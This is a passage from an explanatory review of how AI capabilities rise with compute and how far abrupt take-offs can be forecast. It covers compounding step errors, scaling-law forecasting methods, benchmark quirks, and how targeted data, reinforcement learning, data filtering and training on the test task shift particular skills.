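Compounding explains less about how steeply success rises with compute. When the error per step, ε, is small, the chance of completing all n steps, (1 − ε)^n, is close to e^(−nε). For the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, nε has to fall from 2.3 to about 0.1, so the error rate must fall 22-fold whether the task has 50 steps or 500. Longer tasks reach 50% success at lower error rates, but their curves are no steeper when plotted against the logarithm of the error rate. If every tenfold increase in compute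 halved the error, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about four and a half orders of magnitude of compute, nine times as many as in the forty-domain example.

Compounding therefore produces an abrupt gain only if something cuts the error rate quickly, which post-training can do. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as they looked up words one by one. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, couldn't manage even four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason first, managed more than 100. Under the formula, the error per step fell from at least 16% to about 0.7%, which would raise the success rate on a 32-step task from under 1% to about 80%.

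### When steps aren't independent

Steps in real tasks rarely meet the formula's assumptions. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 95%. It would complete about 52% of 32-step tasks, compared with the 19% in the table. When failures are concentrated in some tasks like this, the model completes more long tasks than the formula implies, and its overall success rate rises more gradually as it improves.

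Success per step can also fall during a task. In a version of the running-total test with one word per turn, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then changed how many mistakes appeared in the record of earlier turns. Even with a flawless record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and the more mistakes the record contained, the worse they did. Models trained to reason before answering did not get worse when the record contained more mistakes. The effect of earlier mistakes matters most in tasks that can still succeed after an error, because it makes recovery harder.

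A model that can fix its own mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. If it gets 95% of steps right and fixes 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 72%. A model that learned to check its work could therefore improve sharply on long tasks without getting more steps right on the first try. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports signs of this in a comparison of failed runs by older and newer models. The newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older ones tended to repeat failed actions.

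Researchers have not settled how well p^n describes real agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this rule, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so success falls off more gradually with length than Ord's rule predicts. In 2026 Ord dropped the idea and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

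*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curve can't support that conclusion either. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the agent fails the hard ones early, and the tasks it hasn't yet failed are mostly easy. The failure rate then seems to decline even if it is constant within every task. As in the forty-domain problem, a gentle curve could hide much steeper ones. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Under several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, Zhao found that repeated runs of five leading models in METR's older data were inconsistent with a constant or falling average failure rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

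Zhao concludes that researchers need to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes such an experiment with 36 combinations of model and task. In 28, a constant failure rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a threshold. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, and strong models stayed close to perfect up to some critical length and then failed. So p^n is a reasonable first guess, but a model with such a cliff could go from failing a 32-step task to passing it almost every time once its critical length passed 32 steps.

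### When the average jumps too

An average stops being smooth when many midpoints fall close together. If 20 of the 40 domains shared a midpoint, they alone would raise the average by 40 points within half an order of magnitude.

Early in training, a language model's total loss drops visibly when the model develops the mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, presumably because this improves its predictions of many tokens at once. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In the standard version, the ability to use context improved at every context length at about the same time, and the loss fell sharply. In the altered version, the improvements came one after another, and the loss fell gradually. This suggests that the average changes more smoothly when improvements are spread out over time. However, the researchers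 had saved fewer copies of the standard model at that stage, which could make separate improvements look simultaneous.

One change in training can also lift many domains together. In the forty-domain example, a new method that helped every domain as much as a tenfold increase in compute would raise the average by 10 points with no extra compute, and four domains would pass their midpoints at once. Reasoning training is the closest real case. On the index's original scale, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and its reasoning model o1 at 2.28, a gap equal to about 11 months of progress. GPT-4.5, released later without reasoning training, scored only 2.09. Developers then applied reasoning training more heavily over successive releases, which may be why Epoch's data show a steeper line from late 2024 onward rather than a single step.

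## Can the point at which a single skill takes off be forecast?

Anyone who knows the midpoint of a steep curve can anticipate the rise. In the forty-domain example, a forecaster with a list of the midpoints could have named the next domain to take off. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the midpoint from models that can barely do the task. They have predicted some take-offs correctly, but mostly only a short way ahead, and only when they could detect some of the skill in weaker models.

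Small errors in measuring a skill's early scores can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a skill follows a simple sigmoid, and two models score 2% and 5%, with the second trained on ten times as much compute as the first. The sigmoid through those points reaches 50% after 4.1 tenfold increases in compute, counting from the first model. If each score comes from 100 questions, one more or one fewer right answer from the second model moves the 50% point to 3.4 or 5.5 tenfold increases, respectively. Those two forecasts differ by a factor of about 100 in compute, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate.

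### Other benchmarks as a measure of scale

Developers usually train only three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to trace a steep curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore pooled 77 models from 21 families. Because some developers get much more ability out of the same amount of compute, they compared the models by their scores on eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, instead of by compute.

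Principal component analysis reduced the eight scores to three numbers per model, which kept about 97% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues then fitted a sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and the constants α and β come from fitting the curve to weaker models. Within a model family, S₁ rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it can serve as a measure of scale.

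In the main test, the researchers used 47 weaker models to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The weaker models were trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The tasks included four from BIG-bench that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts based on compute.

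Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models. The predictions held up even for Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the usual cutoff for the weaker group. This is among the best evidence that the midpoint of a skill known for emergence can be predicted.

But the weaker models had already begun to show these skills. At the usual cutoff, so many of them were nearly perfect at arithmetic that the forecast would have been trivial, so the researchers lowered the cutoff for those tasks to a quarter of that level. They also removed GSM8K from the ordinary benchmarks. They claim only that they can often use models that score slightly above chance to find the transition.

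The formula also needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. A developer who has just finished a model can use it to estimate the result of a more expensive test. Ruan and colleagues used this approach to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from much weaker models on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require a model to take many actions. For a model that doesn't exist yet, someone must first forecast the ordinary scores, which adds another source of error.

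In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the main component mostly reflects model size and carries over poorly to new tasks. Kearns's alternative, in which size influences several abilities that benchmarks measure imperfectly, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan's approach. A stand-in for size can still be useful for forecasting, but it can't explain why only one of two equally large models has learned a skill.

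Forecasting a single task is also harder than forecasting an average. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used compute to predict BIG-bench scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that he could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Part of the difference arises because independent errors partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for 40 tasks each miss by about 20 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of their average misses by only about 3. Owen's use of compute as the predictor may explain some of the rest, because the model families he compared used compute with different efficiency.

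### Measuring very small success rates

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for measuring success rates too small for a normal test to detect. A model keeps attempting a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Its estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

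They trained models with between 30 million and 1.5 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. The formula has the same shape as OpenAI's for HumanEval, with model size in place of compute. Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each problem, because easy problems approach certain success while hard ones are still close to zero. For problems that small models almost never solved, they used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate. They then predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion parameters:

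| Test | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.05% figure, but the other rows are a better guide to what the method can do. The forecast also didn't extend far, since the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. The target model still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The experiment therefore forecast the early part of the rise in performance, which normal tests miss, but didn't test whether the method can forecast the steep part.

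Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not fit their formula. They gave the models eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the success rate accelerated with model size more than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the curve.

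Hu and colleagues proved that having several steps in a task cannot explain this acceleration if every step follows their formula, because the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole task and growth slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a network can contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves faster takes over as the network grows. A curve based on this idea fitted the results better, but they admit that they tested the explanation only superficially. If they are right, results from small models could reflect a mechanism that larger models no longer rely on.

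The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. It is also hard to apply to long tasks. Making 100,000 attempts may be practical for a short program, which takes little time to generate and check, but usually not for a task that takes an agent hours.

### Fine-tuning small models first

A forecaster can also strengthen a faint skill until it becomes measurable. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that when they fine-tuned models on a task, weaker models began to beat chance at it. More fine-tuning data moved the take-off to weaker models still. They described the take-off with a flat line followed by a rising one:

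score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on general text, B is the score before take-off, and A is the slope afterwards. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, so a higher E means that a weaker model can begin to do the task. They modelled the effect of fine-tuning on E as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. The researchers fine-tuned a series of small models on different amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted take-off point without fine-tuning.

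They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They used copies of OpenLLaMA models saved during training, which gave them many levels of ability without training models from scratch. The best estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true take-off point on all four tasks. In some cases, the forecast worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for take-off. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that would give about ten months' warning.

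Ten months would be useful to a developer preparing safeguards, but this was the best result, and Snell and colleagues knew that larger models could do all four tasks. The method also estimates only where the rise starts. A score that has just risen above chance might reach a dangerous level in the next model or take several generations, and predicting which would require a separate forecast.

Fine-tuning also needs training examples. For a dangerous skill, the developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to do it, which is itself hazardous.

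### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A multiple-choice score is calculated in several steps from the probabilities a model learns to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measures how much each step weakens the relationship with compute across five model families.

The calculation begins with the probability that a model gives the right answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the probability by the total probability of the listed options, after which the correlation was that high for only about 40% of questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

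Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It chooses correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but chooses a wrong option if that option gets 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 would therefore not determine the score.

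Each result depends on whether one particular wrong option overtakes the right one in probability, so averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, because it also depends on the wrong options. A forecaster would need a trend for every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers do tend to rise together, so there is some hope of finding such trends. But among models that give the right answer the same probability, the probability of a wrong answer can differ by several orders of magnitude.

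Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tried to find a better input. Ordinary loss counts every token equally, though some tokens reveal much more about a given skill than others. They gave each token its own weight w:

capability score = −(1/N) × Σ w × log(probability of the token)

N is the number of characters in the test text. A sigmoid then converts the capability score into benchmark accuracy. To find the weights, the researchers added a small scoring layer to a language model, then alternated between fitting the sigmoid to known benchmark results and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error.

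The test text contained only 550 examples. The researchers used more than 50 public models, fitting the method to smaller ones and predicting the scores of larger ones from the same series on six benchmarks. They report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The method still has to learn its weights from models with different scores on the benchmark, because if every model scores zero, the results don't show which tokens matter.

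### Forecasts made during training

Some methods make forecasts only once a training run is under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to extrapolate a model's learning curves from its past scores on a task and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, so the researchers didn't have to choose a formula for the curves.

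Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 percentage points. Logistic curves, the usual method, had an average error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers fitted them using the model's true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on an architecture absent from its training data. Its prediction ranges, meant to contain 80% of results, contained 78%.

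These averages are weak evidence about whether abrupt gains can be forecast. Tasks whose scores barely change are easy to predict, and an average over 66 tasks could hide a few badly missed take-offs. The forecast also comes after the developer has paid for a fifth of the run, although that may leave time to prepare safeguards before the model is finished.

Chance may limit such forecasts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites experiments in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper's own experiments used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. In these runs, skills appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier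 words to use for the task.

If large models behave the same way, a forecast based on scale can give only the probability that the next model will acquire a skill, and two developers who follow the same plan could get different results. A researcher can measure that probability by training ten small models, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once.

Looking inside a network may help forecast when a skill will take off. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* covers 30 small language models of identical design that learned to continue a repeated pattern at different times. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, formed first. When it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to continue the pattern (rank correlation 0.977).

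The same warning sign failed in an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself. The simpler mechanism appeared in all ten runs in which the later ability was blocked, so all ten gave false alarms. A stricter rule that combined signs of the mechanism removed the false alarms. To use this method to forecast a skill such as finding software flaws, researchers would need to know which internal mechanisms come before it.

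### Forecasting agents from release dates

Outsiders usually can't see a frontier model's training run or even learn how much compute it used, but they know when developers release models. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast how well the best agents would do on three benchmarks by January 2026.

They first fitted a straight line relating release dates to the best Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted a sigmoid relating Elo to each benchmark's scores. They tested this method by using older results from 38 models to predict later scores on six benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to release dates. Using a principal component of benchmark scores instead of Elo cut the error to 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the necessary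 scores.

The forecasts depended on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and extra attempts to get a model's best performance. The simple setup gave every model the same basic tools, and the strong setup used the best public results.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, strong setup | Forecast date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
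| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume strong elicitation. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would fit it. The other intervals are narrower, but the method had little testing at forecasting that far ahead, since some of the checks on older models covered only two months.

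Later results are comparable with these forecasts only if they come from the same kind of setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% with the best public setup. A hypothetical score of 70% in January 2026 would be above the 54% forecast for simple setups but below the 87% forecast for strong ones.

The forecasts could be too low or too high. Nearly all the models in the fit predate reasoning training, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that such training could make their forecasts too low. Epoch AI's index has risen faster since the first reasoning models, which supports the warning. The sigmoid also predicts benchmark scores from general ability alone, so forecasts can be too low for models such as Claude that are unusually good at coding. But the researchers assumed that a perfect agent would score 100% on SWE-bench Verified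 and Cybench. If a benchmark contains faulty tasks, the true ceiling is lower and forecasts near the top will be too high.

Forecasts by specialists can miss too, as GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on tasks without written reasoning showed.

### No signal, or a new recipe

All of these methods need some measurable sign of the skill or its precursors, and they work best when the next model is trained similarly to earlier ones. Snell and colleagues could still use results from models that failed completely at the skill, adding them to their fit as evidence that take-off hadn't happened yet. But those failures alone don't show whether take-off will come with the next model or many generations later.

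A change in how models are trained can make a forecast wrong even when the signal is clear. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same basic design and data sources, changing only how much of each source they used. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. A curve fitted to one series would have given wrong forecasts for the other.

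*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* measures how quickly such changes affect the whole field. For a given amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a score that 98% of post-trained models should fall below. The researchers fitted this boundary as a sigmoid function of log compute, using models from one period, then checked it on models from the next. Most periods lasted three months.

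On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four include tests of graduate-level science and broad professional knowledge. On difficult maths problems, the boundary kept rising, so old results underestimated what developers could achieve with the same compute. The researchers compared models only within the range of compute they had already seen, so even the four stable results don't show that the boundary would hold for a much larger model.

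This lets forecasters notice that a recipe has changed when too many new models score above the old boundary. By then, though, developers have already released the models that beat the forecast.

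## How do targeted data and specialized training lift one domain above the trend?

Developers can make a model far better at one skill than its size or general ability would suggest, sometimes with less than a thousandth of its original training compute. They can train it on more text about the subject, reward it for solving that kind of problem, or connect it to tools. The model's average loss may hardly change.

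### Same loss, different skills

Loss is a reliable guide to ability only among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). The paper compares two network designs, one much harder to train well. On several tests, models with the same loss got the same scores regardless of design, though the better design needed less compute to reach each loss.

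Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the relationship with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to a test, and found that the two follow a curve:

task loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that any amount of training on the same corpus could reach on the general text, and E₂ is the lowest it could reach on the test. K and κ are fitted constants that set the curve's scale and shape.

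The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models landed on the old curve. Models with a different size, context length or optimizer settings did. Replacing a transformer, the usual network design, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, kept the models close to the curve. Switching between corpora such as C4 (general web text), FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for their educational value) and The Pile (a mixed collection) put the models on a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

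Two models with the same general loss can therefore differ in how well they answer science questions if they were trained on different data. The curve also held on a science test where one model never scored above chance, so changing the training data could improve a skill before any test score shows it. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, with about 420 million parameters. Their main charts average results over nine tests, so the effect on a single skill could be larger or smaller.

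Shifting data towards one subject costs the rest of the model very little. The usual formula for loss helps to explain why:

L = ε + A / p^α + B / d^β

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Suppose β is 0.3 and the last term contributes 0.2 nats to the loss. Suppose also that a developer with 10 trillion tokens of training text replaces 1% of it with chemistry text, which doesn't help the model with any other subject. The model then trains on 1% less general text, so the last term grows by about 0.3%, or 0.0006 nats. It also trains on an extra 100 billion tokens of chemistry.

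### Adding data on one subject

An early example is Minerva, which Google announced in 2022. Google made it by further training PaLM, its largest language model at the time, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. PaLM had scored about 9% on MATH, the set of competition problems, and Minerva scored about 34% with the same number of parameters, 540 billion. The extra training used tens of billions of tokens, a small addition to the 780 billion used to train PaLM.

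Scaling PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters had raised its MATH score by only about 7 points. A version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored about 14%, higher than the largest PaLM. A forecast of Google's maths scores based on how PaLM improved with size would have been much too low, even though the general model had changed little.

Developers have since moved this kind of targeting into the first stage of training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives several examples from technical reports. Google and Meta used benchmark results to choose among data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3. Stability AI reworded some of the training text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Minerva could be compared with PaLM, the same model before the extra data. A model that gets targeted data from the start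 has no such earlier version, so the size of the effect is much harder to measure.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can produce an even larger gain without any new text about the subject. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The training problems, largely maths and code, had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers without showing it examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME maths contest, its accuracy rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

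The starting model was the same, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gain. But the trained model mixed languages in its reasoning, its answers were hard to read, and it remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added more training stages in DeepSeek-R1 to fix these problems.

Results from thousands of open models suggest that post-training helps some subjects far more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares models before post-training with the boundary described earlier, which 98% of post-trained models should fall below. These base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests professional knowledge, but well below it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. At 10^24 operations, the boundary was about 54% on those MATH problems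 and 83% on IFEval.

A plausible reason is that training with rewards can help a model use what it knows more effectively but can't easily supply facts missing from its training data. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, though, because developers fine-tuned some of the post-trained models on worked examples or on text from one field.

### Tools and gains measured in compute

Better tools and instructions can raise a score without changing the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many SWE-bench Verified problems with the best public setup as with a simple one. That gain was larger than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast from more than a year of new models.

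In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing such different improvements, called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve as much on the same test. They estimated that most of the tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The techniques usually cost a small fraction as much as the original training.

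The unit needs care, because it depends on how much compute helps on the test in question. If a score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of g points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(g/s)

If a tenfold increase in compute raises a test score by 10 points, a technique that adds 10 points is worth 10 times the compute. If the same increase raises the score by only 2 points, the technique is worth 100,000 times the compute. A large multiple can therefore mean that the technique is very good, or that extra compute barely helps on that test. The multiple also applies only to that test. A model with a better search tool may answer questions about recent events as well as a model with 20 times the compute, but it won't match that model at algebra.

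### Taking a subject out of the data

The reverse experiment removes one subject from the training data and keeps the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more of about 6,200 terms taken from papers on biology with possible uses in weapons. This strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The researchers repeated a small part of the remaining text so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

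They tested the models on four general benchmarks and on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, answers not listed in the prompt | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
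| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 55.8% | 55.9% |

For the first row, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to four possible answers. Guessing would score 25%, and the filtered model did no better. The average over the four general tests fell only from 56.05% to 55.53%, so the two models would look nearly equal from that average alone.

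The filtered model still scored above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because of clues in the options. On the full set of questions, always choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

They also checked whether filtering had left the model with less practice at multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, and the filtered model remained about 10 points behind. Missing knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap.

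The experiment probably exaggerates how much biology knowledge filtering would remove from an ordinary model of this size. The researchers had added scientific text to the final training stage so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, which gave the filter more to remove. The test also measures factual knowledge, which is only one part of the ability to do dangerous laboratory work.

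Tools can undo part of the effect of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on a new set of 1,000 biology questions. Extra training was less effective. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of papers on the missing topics, and the models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards did. But Google used tens of billions of tokens for Minerva, so the result doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist training on a much larger collection.

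Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one version they removed whole documents, and in another only the individual tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

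For the largest models, the answer was about a thirtieth as much with document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth with token filtering. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in the other subjects. Another AI model graded written answers to common health questions, and it marked the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

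Because loss falls slowly with compute, even a 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a modest difference in loss. If loss fell as the 0.1 power of compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss about 2.4 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one 1.4 times as high. Rathi and Radford put the range of compute they covered at two orders of magnitude, which is less than 7,000-fold, so the figure seems to rely on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained.

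Their finding about scale is probably more important. The slowdown grew with the size of the model, because medical loss fell more slowly with compute when medical text was missing. Suppose that medical loss is proportional to C^(−a) in unfiltered models and to C^(−b) in filtered ones, where C is compute and b is smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, every hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. The gap between two developers with different data could therefore widen in one subject as they scale up, even if their general scores stay equal. However, Rathi and Radford's largest model is far smaller than today's leading systems, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that scale.

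### Training on the test task

Sometimes a model scores higher because it was trained on the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and it differs from cheating, in which the model is trained on the test questions themselves. But it can make a model seem to have advanced more than it has.

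They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Their formula for accuracy was

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

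The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose more than 10 points from chance level.

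As a check, the researchers deliberately reproduced the lead by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice material. These models scored 9 points higher than untouched copies on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further on that material, the leads disappeared.

Another experiment separated knowledge from familiarity with the format. The standard method for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both cases, and memorized answers would have helped under either method, so the newer models had mainly become better at taking multiple-choice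 tests.

Training on the task also changed the model size at which abilities seemed to emerge. With more of this training, smaller models beat chance, and the sudden rise in scores gradually became a steady one. This happened even on MMLU, where Du and colleagues had still found a late take-off after changing the scoring method. The result also agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models take off earlier.

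A jump on a benchmark could therefore reflect a better grasp of the format, practice at the skill itself, or a rise in general ability. In maths, format and skill are hard to separate. A model that trains on 600,000 problems has learned some maths, so this practice could erase a lead that newer models had gained through real learning. Equal scores after practice show that the older models could catch up with little extra training, but they don't show that the newer models' skill was an illusion.

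Whether a gain came from targeted training matters more for forecasting than for judging danger. If a model gained 20 points by practicing one kind of task, forecasters have little reason to expect the same gain in other skills or in the next release. But a model that can find software flaws because it was trained to is as useful to an attacker as one that learned the skill without targeted training. The result also means that a low score before such training offers limited reassurance when brief fine-tuning could raise it.

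Maths appears to have improved by more than this kind of practice explains. The models that kept raising the boundary for hard maths had already been post-trained, usually with plenty of practice material, so better methods are a more likely cause than familiarity with the questions.

### How far specialized training spreads

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training in one domain partly carries over to others, and that how much carries over depends on what kind of thing the model learns. If training improved every domain equally, it would raise the general trend and no domain would stand out. Developers would have to pay to train each skill separately if the gains stayed entirely within one domain, a possibility Epoch AI calls the contingent world.

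Training in how to answer questions seems to help fairly broadly across subjects. The practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU came from other benchmarks, yet they raised scores on a test that covers 57 subjects. Training in step-by-step reasoning appears to help even more broadly. DeepSeek-R1 lasted far longer than DeepSeek-V3 in the running-total exercise described earlier, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 on that exercise. OpenAI's first reasoning models also improved on Epoch's general index, not just in maths. These comparisons are less rigorous than a controlled experiment because outsiders don't know everything that went into training either company's models.

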